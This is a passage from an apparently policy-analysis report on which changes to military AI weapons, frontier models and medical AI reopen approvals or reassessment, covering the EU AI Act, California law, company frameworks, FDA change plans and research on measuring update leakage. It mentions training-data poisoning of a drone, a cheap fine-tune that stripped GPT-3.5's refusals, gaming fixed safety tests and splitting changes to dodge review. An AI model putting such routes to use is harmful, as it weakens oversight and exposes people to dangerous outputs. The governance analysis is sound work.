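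The lawyers have a better claim to review it, since their clause covers modifications of any size. The ambulance result matters to them because the law of war protects medical transport. They would probably want the larger test before giving an opinion. But if the service classed the retraining as maintenance, they might not hear about the result.

Under continuous authorization, the update could pass the security checks within hours. The pipeline would confirm where the file came from and scan the surrounding software. It would probably not detect that an enemy had added doctored pictures to the training data so that the model ignored launchers with a certain marking. Live fire testing is more likely to reveal such an attack, because the manual requires it to include data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train or test a model). With a conventional authorization, the official might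 decide that new weights were not a significant change and wait until the term expired to review the system again.

The airworthiness certificate would normally stay in force unless, for example, the model also steered the drone toward whatever it recognized, or a larger model overheated a processor shared with the flight controls. The interoperability certificate would also stay in force as long as the drone sent the same kinds of message. But if the contractor had added "farm machinery" as a new label in the drone's reports, and another service's display could not read it, the interoperability testers would have to review the drone again.

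So a harmless new label could reopen the interoperability certificate, while a change that puts ambulances at greater risk could fail to reopen the senior approval. Each office is applying its own rule reasonably. But an official in one office could see five other approvals still in force and take them as evidence about the new model, when they concern the old model or a different question.

### Where judgments of significance leave room for evasion

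Several of the rules, like the 2003 demand for "no significant manufacturing risks", depend on a word with no numerical threshold. A change reopens the approval of an autonomous weapon only if it makes the weapon "substantially" different, tests after a change must be "appropriate", and testers revisit their readiness reviews after "significant program perturbations". Some vagueness is unavoidable, because nobody can list every future change in advance. But the people running the program that makes the change are usually the first to judge its importance, and their schedule can give them a reason to call it minor.

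A program might try to avoid review by splitting one large change into several small ones. A drone approved for desert could move to scrubland, then farmland, then the edge of a town, with each step looking minor. The 2023 directive offers some protection because officials must compare the weapon with the version that passed the senior review rather than the previous one. They would therefore compare use at the edge of a town with use in the desert, and that difference is large.

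The protection works only if somebody makes the comparison at every step. The directive calls for acquisition rules that require programs to document any decision that a weapon falls into an exempt category. Scharre described this as a box to check, so that no weapon is overlooked. The directive contains no similar requirement for a program that decides an earlier approval still covers its changed weapon. Configuration boards record why they accepted a change, but they need not explain why it stays within the scope of the senior review. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if a service or agency asks.

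A program might also try to avoid senior review by calling a weapon semi-autonomous. If an operator sends the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model in an area, the program could argue that the operator selected the target group. The 2023 directive makes this harder to argue because a specific target group must now be a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not just a model of tank. Scharre considered this the most significant clarification in the document. The directive also clarifies that a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior review unless another exemption applies, so a program can't avoid review by describing only the mode in which an operator chooses the targets.

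Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means and that the definitions need updating. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that officials tend to look for autonomy in the drone or missile that delivers the force, but the software that assigns targets to many drones may run somewhere else.

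If the contractor in the invented case moved its recognition model from the drone to a command center, the drone might look like a remotely controlled aircraft, and retraining the model might look like an update to an information system. The directive's definition depends on what a system does, so it could still cover the drone and the software together. CSIS wants the department to say so explicitly. It also wants autonomous systems fielded faster, so the proposal isn't meant to delay them.

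Outsiders cannot easily tell how often programs split or relabel changes. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The article suggested that proposed weapons may not have combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or that officials may have waived the review for any that did. Either way, for at least the first six years the department had no completed review to compare with a modified weapon. The spokesperson's statement predates the 2023 rule on modified weapons and is not evidence of evasion.

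Programs could remove some of the uncertainty by agreeing on numerical limits before fielding. The drone's original approval might allow retraining for the same targets and terrain, provided that the model marked no more than 1% of protected vehicles as targets in a test on at least 5,000 withheld pictures. Any update that failed would go back to the senior officials. Such a limit could be among the criteria that Manual 5000.101 requires. But the program manager writes those criteria, and one who plans to retrain every month has a reason to choose a limit that the updates will pass.

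## Deciding which changes reopen an approval: the rules for frontier AI

Companies usually decide for themselves whether to release a frontier model, so there is often no official approval for a later change to reopen. Instead, a developer that modifies a model may be legally required to assess it again, send a regulator an updated report or publish a new account of its risks. Most of these duties, like several of the military ones, depend on whether someone considers the change significant.

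### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a conventional approval in its rules for high-risk systems. These include AI intended for listed uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Before selling one, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets requirements such as those on accuracy, human oversight and risk management. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

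If the provider later makes a substantial modification, the system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a change is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

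The first condition allows for predetermined changes. A provider that describes a future change in the original assessment, with evidence that the system would still comply, can make the change later without a new assessment. *Recital 128*, in the European Commission's AI Act Explorer, applies the same idea to systems that keep learning in use. The recital calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance. The article, which is the binding text, is less strict on this point and covers only changes that do affect compliance.

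*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical retailer that uses a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the tool to choose employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyzes video, the modification is probably substantial. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, which could change how accurate it is for different demographic groups. It might lower the score needed to reach the shortlist, which alters neither the code nor the training data. Or the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one.

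In each case, whether a change reopens the approval depends partly on what the provider wrote in the first assessment. Schnurr describes the breadth of that assessment as a strategic choice, because a broad one leaves fewer later changes to reassess. The provider is in much the same position as a military program manager who writes the criteria for retesting a weapon.

When a modified product needs a new assessment, the EU's general guide to product rules lets the manufacturer skip tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. That is sensible for a machine with a new guard rail, but a provider that retrains a model may not know which aspects are unaffected until it has tested them.

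Predetermined changes can also cause trouble in other systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' surgical risk. A second system uses the score to advise on anesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor's assessment allowed for this change, so it isn't a substantial modification. But the other two vendors validated their systems on the old scores, so the alarms may now work less well and patients may be at greater risk.

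None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that. A provider could therefore avoid the rules by leaving an old design alone, even if a redesign would make it safer, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

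### A provider's own updates to a general-purpose model

Frontier models come under a separate part of the Act, on general-purpose AI models. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, poses systemic risk.

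Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, the initial training that gives it its general abilities. Everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle. The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

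These duties apply whether or not anything has changed, so a provider can't escape them by calling an update minor. But because they are continuous, they set no natural point at which an outsider can ask for evidence about a new version. A company could release ten successive versions built from one pretraining run, and they would all count as one model under the law.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets some of those moments. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories in February, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

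Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on each model with systemic risk. The report has to justify why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code's examples include:

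- further training, new tools or more computing time per answer that materially change what the model can do or tends to do
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- a discovery that the earlier tests were less valid than they seemed

If the developer deliberately causes the change, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before making the change available on the market. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will follow within a month. Each update includes a changelog.

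This is the best of the existing rules for frontier models. It combines event and time triggers, and requires developers to say in advance what would prove them wrong. It also covers tools and computing time, which developers can adjust without changing the weights. Its weakness is that the developer is the first to judge whether a change meets the "materially" standard, and the public does not normally see the full report.

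In a staged release, it is also unclear whether a trial with a small share of users already requires the finished assessment. Developers often try out a new version by sending it to randomly chosen users or to a public site where people compare anonymous models. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Providers of high-risk systems have a regulated route for such trials, but Schnurr found no equivalent for general-purpose models. Requiring the assessment for every trial would make cautious testing expensive, while requiring it for none would let a company serve a new version to many people for months as a test.

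The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

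### Modifying another company's model

Many businesses fine-tune somebody else's model, meaning they train it further on their own data. In principle, the European Commission treats such a business as the provider of a new model, with duties of its own, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

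Suppose the original model has 100 billion weights and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the total is

6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × (5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

and a third of that is 10<sup>25</sup>. A law firm that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of contracts uses about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, or one part in 500,000 of the original training. To reach the threshold, it would need nearly 17 trillion tokens.

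If the firm doesn't know how much computing power the developer used and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. This fallback stays the same however much computing power the developer used. If the developer had used 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a firm using the fallback would have a threshold thirty times lower than the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that would otherwise apply. The fallback would rise if the Commission raised the systemic-risk threshold, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April 2026 that it had not committed to this, although experts and EU governments had urged an update.

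The Commission chose a relative threshold so that people who modify small models would not be at a disadvantage. It acknowledged that few modifications may currently meet the threshold. Its *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit, because most businesses can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. A business that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own modification, but it must also take on the systemic-risk duties if they applied to the original model. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

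The main argument for using computing power is that it is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and removed much of its resistance to harmful requests. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites Hacker and Holweg's argument that the compute threshold may miss two methods that need hardly any training: knowledge editing, which rewrites selected facts stored in the weights, and activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs.

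An alternative is to measure the model's behavior. The JRC, the Commission's research service, has discussed comparing the original and modified models' capabilities, or their answers to individual questions, to help decide whether a modified model is new. Such a test would detect the effect of the ten harmful examples if it included harmful requests. It would also cost more than checking how much compute the modification used, and somebody would have to choose the questions.

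### California's rule on substantially modified models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a total that includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, the developer must publish a transparency report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators in the report.

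The statute leaves "substantial modification" undefined and requires each large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides when a modified model needs a new report. Two companies could therefore make the same change, and only one would have to disclose it.

This arrangement still has some force, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general could check compliance much more easily if a company wrote "any increase of five points on our biology test" into its framework than if it wrote "a meaningful change in risk," but no official has to approve either wording.

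### What the companies' frameworks count as a change

The first company frameworks set numerical thresholds for when to test a model again. In 2023 Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months. OpenAI's draft framework of the same year set the threshold at a twofold increase. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase or three months of progress in fine-tuning. An outsider with access to the training records could have checked whether a company followed any of these rules.

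Later versions rely more on judgment:

- **Anthropic.** Version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of how that model affects the earlier analysis.
- **OpenAI.** The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework covered new frontier models and incremental updates whose capabilities grew unexpectedly. It also covered significant changes in deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights, if they meant that the existing reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applied.
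- **Google DeepMind.** In its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, the company committed to a further risk assessment of later versions of a model that had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

These rules have different gaps. Anthropic's reporting interval limits how long small changes can accumulate without a reassessment, however the company judges each one. OpenAI's 2025 rule was the most explicit about deployment, which matters because the same weights can be far more dangerous once outsiders can fine-tune them. Google DeepMind's rule depended mainly on growth in capability, so a version with weaker safeguards but no greater capability might not have triggered it.

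The companies had a reason to abandon multiples of computing power, because developers had learned to make large gains with training methods that use relatively little of it, and a fixed multiple would have missed those gains. But they could have used another number, such as a change in score on a named test. They chose the words "significantly" and "meaningful" instead, which gave up a measurable standard, as the Pentagon did when it dropped "measurable" from its exit criteria in 2003.

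### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed rule for approving changes in advance. Medical device manufacturers normally need its authorization for a modification that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Developers of medical AI wanted to retrain their models more often than that process allowed. In 2019 the agency proposed a two-part plan. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that it would state what kinds of change to expect and how the manufacturer would control them. Congress gave such plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

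A manufacturer submits its predetermined change control plan with the device application, and the FDA reviews both together. The plan has three parts.

The first describes the modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. For example, "retrain the model to accept scans from two more brands of scanner" could qualify, but "improve the algorithm over time" would be too vague. The manufacturer also states whether the updates will be automatic and whether every hospital will get the same version.

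The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will collect data, keep test data separate from training data, retrain the model, measure performance, deliver the update, and inform users. Each planned change needs acceptance criteria, set before anyone knows the results.

The third part is an impact assessment. The manufacturer compares the device with and without each modification, weighs the benefits against the risks, and considers how the modifications might affect one another.

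Suppose the device flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows the manufacturer to release a version retrained for the two new scanners if that version detects at least 92% of strokes in 2,000 withheld scans, raises no more false alarms than the old version, and performs adequately for both sexes and all age groups. A version that detects 94% and meets the other conditions can go to hospitals without a new application, but one that detects 91% can't be released under the plan, even if the manufacturer considers the difference trivial.

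Some changes fall outside the plan whatever their results. Using the software to detect tumors would change its intended use and would normally need a new application. So would a modification that the plan did not describe, if it was significant enough to need authorization. A change to the plan's acceptance criteria also generally needs the FDA's review. Most of the AI rules lack this arrangement, in which a manufacturer proposes its own limits but a regulator must accept them and the manufacturer can't relax them alone.

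Practice has fallen short of the design. Even clear limits in a plan are of little use to a hospital if it cannot see them, and Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current FDA submissions that found a persistent lack of transparency and missing technical details that reviewers would need to judge a model's reliability.

Users may also need to hear about permitted changes because, as Ferrario and Hatherley point out, an allowed update can alter how people ought to rely on a system. A radiologist who has learned that the stroke software often misses small bleeds may keep checking for them after an update has fixed that fault and introduced another. Ferrario and Hatherley propose setting the thresholds for disclosure below those for renewed assessment.

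### Why such a plan is harder to write for a general-purpose model

The stroke software has one task, and doctors can establish the right answer for each scan. A general-purpose model may both write contracts and debug software, and neither task has an agreed pass mark. Schnurr makes the related legal point that a general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment that defines its purpose, so there is no assessed baseline to compare a change with.

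The effects of a change are also harder to confine. A developer that fine-tunes a model to be more helpful with programming may make it more helpful to someone writing malicious code, so the plan would have to set limits for many abilities that the developer did not mean to alter. People who want to misuse a model also look for whatever the last test did not cover, a problem that does not arise with software that detects strokes. The next section covers the testing needed to prove that an update stayed within its declared scope.

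The developer may also not know in advance which changes to declare. A device manufacturer can plan to support two more scanners next year, but a frontier developer may discover a new training method in March and use it in May, and it could not have described the method's effects in a plan written the previous autumn.

A plan for the whole model is therefore unrealistic at present, but plans for some of its parts look feasible. A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons has one purpose, and testers can count how many dangerous requests it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. A developer could declare in advance that it will retrain the filter every month and release a new version only if it misses no more dangerous requests than the approved one on a withheld and regularly renewed test. A similar limit might work for compressed copies of a model, because testers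 can compare nearly every answer with the original's. Changes to a model's instructions are harder to plan for, since one new sentence can affect every task.

### Three proposed triggers

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace "material change" with three types of trigger, each with its own duty. In their scorecard, they found that nobody outside a company can match a served model to its safety tests.

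| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A shift beyond a set limit on a group of benchmarks, a significant change in what the model refuses on a fixed safety test, or a dangerous capability it did not have before | Evaluate the model again in full, and possibly reconsider its legal classification |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit under an unchanged model name | Update the documentation |
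| Component | A change to instructions, filters, information retrieval, routing, tools, computing time per answer or the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

Under this arrangement, how much a developer must do depends on the evidence. A new filter does not by itself require months of testing, but the developer must disclose it, and outsiders can then look for effects. The arrangement also covers the parts of the deployed system that the Commission's compute threshold misses.

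Nobody has tried the triggers in practice. Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative and leave open the hardest decisions: which behaviors should matter and how to calibrate the limits for drift. If the limit is too low, ordinary variation in a model's answers will set off the trigger every week. If it is too high, the trigger will miss a change that affects only one answer in ten thousand, even if that answer explains how to culture a pathogen.

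Developers are also tempted to train for a safety test that never changes, as they are when military testing uses a fixed set of pictures. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders prompts that the developer can't see, but they expect this to reduce the problem, not end it.

The component list also leaves out the model's weights, naming only the parts around the model. A small fine-tune would be covered only if someone ran tests and found drift or a change in capability. Adding "any change to the weights" to the list would close this gap with little extra work, since the duty is only to log and disclose.

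### One update under each rule

Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-weight model makes three changes to its chatbot. It adds an instruction to finish tasks without stopping to ask for confirmation. It raises the biology filter's blocking threshold from a risk score of 0.6 to 0.8, because the filter had been blocking students' homework. And it fine-tunes the model on 20 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant answers directly, without warnings. The fine-tune takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, or one part in 2.5 million of the original training compute.

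The table shows whether each change would probably trigger a duty. The first row assumes that a customer has built the model into a high-risk recruitment tool, and the second assumes that a customer made the changes to its own copy of the model.

| Rule | New instruction | Relaxed filter | Small fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Only if it reaches the tool, was unforeseen and affects compliance | Unlikely; the filter has little to do with recruitment | Yes, if unforeseen and it affects compliance, for example by making rankings less accurate for one group |
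| EU compute threshold | No; it involves no training | No; it involves no training of the model | No; far below a third |
| EU code of practice | If it materially undermines the risk justification | Probably, if the justification relied on the filter | If it materially undermines the risk justification |
| California | Depends on the company's own criteria | Depends on the company's own criteria | Depends on the company's own criteria |
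| OpenAI's 2025 framework | If existing reports no longer reasonably apply | Probably, if the safeguards report relied on the filter | If capability grows unexpectedly or existing reports no longer apply |
| A plan on the FDA's model | New review unless declared | Allowed if declared and within the limit for missed requests | New review unless declared |
| Abraham and Bucknall's triggers | Log and disclose | Log and disclose | Nothing unless tests show drift or a change in capability |

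The fine-tune is the least likely of the three changes to trigger a duty under these rules. It uses less computing power than the EU threshold and would probably add nothing to the model's measured capabilities, because it trains the model to give out information it already contains. Yet it may do more than the other two changes to make the model answer a dangerous question. The relaxed filter is the most likely to trigger a duty, because developers tend to name filters when they explain why a model is safe to release.

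The new instruction looks like a convenience, so a company might not think to check it against its risk report. That may be reasonable for a chatbot that only writes text. But if the same instruction is given to an agent that can send email or delete files, it removes the step where a person could have stopped a mistake.

The three changes also interact. The fine-tuned model is more likely to answer a dangerous biology question, and the relaxed filter is less likely to block the answer. Suppose the model used to answer 2% of such questions and the filter let through 5% of those answers, so one question in a thousand got a harmful reply. If the update raises those figures to 10% and 20%, one question in fifty gets a harmful reply, twenty times as many as before. Testing the fine-tuned model with the old filter would have shown a fivefold increase, and testing the relaxed filter with the old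 model would have shown a fourfold increase.

Of the rules in the table, the EU code is the best suited to catching this, because its test is whether the whole argument for the model's safety still holds. But a developer that releases the changes in three separate weeks might apply that test to each change separately. The code's six-monthly update would eventually cover the changes together, but by then users might have had the combined version for months.

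## Testing an update before it is released

All of these rules depend on someone finding out what an update changed, preferably before users do. The usual method is regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests after a change. This works well for most conventional software, but it is much harder to know which tests to repeat for a neural network.

### Modular software and neural networks

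Programmers usually build a large program from modules, each doing one job and exchanging data with the others through a defined interface. Suppose a payroll program has separate modules for tax and holiday pay. If a programmer corrects a tax rate, the team reruns the tests for the tax module and for every module that uses its results. The holiday pay module doesn't use the tax results, so its output should be the same as before. If a test fails, the fault is probably in the few lines that changed.

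The method can still miss problems. Modules sometimes affect one another through a shared database, and developers may not rerun enough tests, as DOT&E suspected after functions broke in the F-35's 30R08 software. But the team can at least use the program's structure to work out where to look for problems.

A neural network uses largely the same weights for every question, so a weight that helps it answer medical questions may also help it answer legal ones. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training examples, and ignores everything else unless the developer adds a further goal. For a small update, the effect on an unrelated question is roughly

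Δs ≈ Σ gᵢΔwᵢ

where s is the score the model gives to one possible answer, Δwᵢ is the change in weight i, and gᵢ is how strongly the score depends on that weight. With billions of weights, the sum is unlikely to be exactly zero. Usually it is too small to matter, but if the model was nearly undecided between two answers, a slight shift in the scores can change its choice.

### Smaller and more frequent military tests

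Military testers have a related problem, because a modern aircraft combines so much software and hardware that a change in one part can affect others unexpectedly. *Continuous Integration Test and Evaluation Concept of Operations* (Fisher, Jimenez and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that the Pentagon's developmental testing office has proposed. Its principle is to "integrate and test early, small, and often". Engineers who combine a few parts at a time can usually tell which one caused a failure. If they wait for one large test near the end, faults build up between parts that nobody has tried together.

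Fisher and colleagues say software developers can work this way cheaply because software is composable, meaning that developers can combine its parts in new ways at almost no cost, and executable, meaning that they can run it to see what happens. A half-built aircraft is neither composable nor executable, so engineers would begin with computer models of the parts and replace them with hardware as it arrives. They might check a change against a simplified model during the day and run the detailed model in overnight regression tests. Once an aircraft is in service, its data would turn the models into a digital twin, a copy of that particular aircraft that exchanges data with it. Engineers could then try an update on the twin before installing it on the aircraft.

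There is little evidence yet of how well this would work. The paper's industry example comes from a company's own account of its methods, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the department has wanted earlier and more frequent testing for decades. A test on a digital twin is also only as reliable as the twin, and a realistic one may take years to build, as the F-35 program's simulator did.

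The approach carries over only partly to AI. A developer can easily make an exact copy of a model and run thousands of test questions on it overnight, so it doesn't need a digital twin. But nobody can take out the part of a model that answers legal questions, test it separately and put it back. Users are also harder to copy than the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "deployment simulation" among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

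Military policy does not yet fully require this kind of testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared the department's policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins, and collecting users' feedback throughout. Only the policies for the software pathway required test plans built around repeated cycles. Policies for the two pathways that account for most weapons spending (major systems, and rapid prototyping and fielding) required repeated testing only for cybersecurity. Whether a drone's recognition model must be tested repeatedly may therefore depend on which pathway its program chose.

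GAO also examined eight programs and found no evidence that they had used these practices in testing. Officials from nearly half of the programs said they had not consulted testers while writing the acquisition strategy. This can cause problems later, because testers depend on the contract to get the manufacturer's data and models. Air Force testers said getting them had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation.

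The department and the Navy objected that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays, and the auditors clarified that the delays had several causes. The Navy also rejected one of the 13 recommendations, a call for formal agreements on how users would take part in testing. According to GAO, all 13 were still open in March 2026, and officials planned to finish most of the policy changes between the end of 2026 and January 2028. The audit compared documents with good practice, so it doesn't show how many faults repeated testing would have caught.

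### Declaring where an update may change behavior

Developers need to decide what counts as a pass. An update is supposed to change some answers, so a test that rejected every difference would reject every useful update. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) propose using a "declared change envelope" to separate intended changes from unintended ones.

Before training, the developer specifies which inputs the update may affect, such as medical questions, and publishes a hash of the specification so that nobody can change it afterward without detection. After training, the developer runs the old and new models on the same sample of traffic and compares their decisions. Every differing decision on an input outside the declared scope counts as leakage. If leakage is low enough, the developer can certify that it is below a stated limit, with a stated chance of error.

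The test does not require known correct answers, so the developer can run it on ordinary traffic without paying experts to label it. Predetermined change plans rely on such evidence being available, but Usama and Qadir knew of no earlier method that produced it for language models.

The total share of decisions that an update changes has two components:

total change = mλ(in) + (1 − m)λ(out)

Here m is the share of traffic inside the declared scope, λ(in) is the share of decisions that change inside it, and λ(out), the leakage, is the share that change outside it. In one experiment, a medical update had 18.4% of the traffic in its scope. It changed 22.1% of decisions there and 9.9% of decisions elsewhere:

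0.184 × 22.1% + 0.816 × 9.9% = 4.1% + 8.1%, or about 12%

So only about a third of the changed decisions were medical. Without leakage, the total change would still have been 4.1%, and a test with a 2% limit on total change would have rejected the update. A 13% limit would have let the actual update through, even though most of the decisions it changed were not medical.

A developer could abuse the method by declaring a scope that covers all traffic, because m is then 1 and nothing can leak. A certificate therefore has to state what share of traffic the scope covers, and a regulator should be suspicious if that share is large.

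### How far the updates leaked

Usama and Qadir tested the method on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. They counted the option letter a model preferred as its decision. Their two main models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, both small and open. They updated both with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the original ones.

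The medical and legal updates trained the models on 2,000 questions from each field. The policy update imitated a company rule by teaching the models to file science and technology news under business. The table gives results from one training run of each update. Its last column shows leakage when the researchers repeated the training with a technique called anchoring.

| Model and update | Traffic in scope | Changed inside scope | Changed outside scope | Share of all changes inside scope | Changed outside scope, with anchoring |
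|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 18.4% | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | 11.1% | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, policy | 8.9% | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical | 18.4% | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal | 11.1% | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% | 3.1% |
| Llama, policy | 8.9% | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% | 2.7% |

Across runs, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions changed by the medical, legal and policy updates were within scope. An ordinary regression test that compared accuracy before and after an update would have missed some of the out-of-scope changes. For every 1,000 questions outside the scope of Qwen's medical update, about 44 answers changed from wrong to right, 33 from right to wrong, and 22 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points, so the test would have shown a small improvement even though nearly a tenth of the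 answers had changed.

As a side effect, the policy update partly taught the models to choose the letter C, because in the news questions business was always option C and science and technology was always option D. More than 80% of the changed answers outside the update's scope moved to C, whatever the question was about. When the researchers shuffled the options during training, leakage on Qwen fell from 21.8% to 7.9%. A developer who tested only news classification would have seen the update work as intended and missed this side effect.

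Another update trained Qwen on 400 deliberately false facts. The model judged every training answer false, so it learned to avoid answers it judged true. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 7.6%, well below the 28.6% expected from guessing.

Neither a judge that read an update's declared scope nor a comparison with its training data predicted much better than chance where the update would leak, meaning which answers outside that scope would change. The old model's confidence was a better predictor. The medical and legal updates changed 50% to 60% of the out-of-scope decisions that had been nearly tied, but at most 0.4% of the most confident ones. A low-compute trial run of the same update was usually the best predictor. Even so, a developer who relied on such forecasts to keep leakage to 5% would have had to declare 19% to 40% of all traffic as in scope.

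The updates in these experiments were much smaller than the training that turns a frontier model into its next version, and each had a single task. But leakage still occurred in larger models. On the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen, the medical update leaked about 7% and the policy update about 14% to 15%.

### Anchoring an update to the old model

Anchoring changes what the training rewards. The developer collects a sample of unlabeled prompts, records how the old model divides its probability among the possible answers, and penalizes the new model for departing from that:

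training loss = error on the new task + β × difference from the old model

A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one's decisions. The anchoring prompts have to resemble real use in format. Anchoring on general chat text barely reduced leakage in multiple-choice decisions, while multiple-choice questions from outside the test pool worked nearly as well as those from inside it.

Without anchoring, no LoRA update received a certificate for 5% leakage. With anchoring, all six combinations in the table received one, although the medical updates needed a larger β than the table shows. These certificates took between 200 and 1,750 samples. The researchers had also set aside about 12,000 questions that they had not used with any model during development. When they retrained the updates and tested them on these questions, all six received certificates again.

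They also tried simpler remedies. Training for less time left too much leakage. Scaling the policy update down to a quarter of its strength removed about half of the intended change and still leaked more than 4%.

Anchoring reduced Qwen's improvement across all the medical questions from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. Even with anchoring, updates to a third model, Mistral-7B, usually failed to qualify, as did the false-facts update on Llama. Anchoring also teaches the new model to reproduce the old one's decisions, including its mistakes, which can prevent an improvement from spreading beyond the declared scope.

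Reinforcement learning on math problems with checkable answers was a partial exception. Without anchoring, it changed only 0.8% to 2% of multiple-choice decisions on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama. But it also changed the substance of roughly one in ten short written answers to unrelated questions. Rerunning the old model under slightly different conditions changed about one in twenty.

### How many samples a certificate needs

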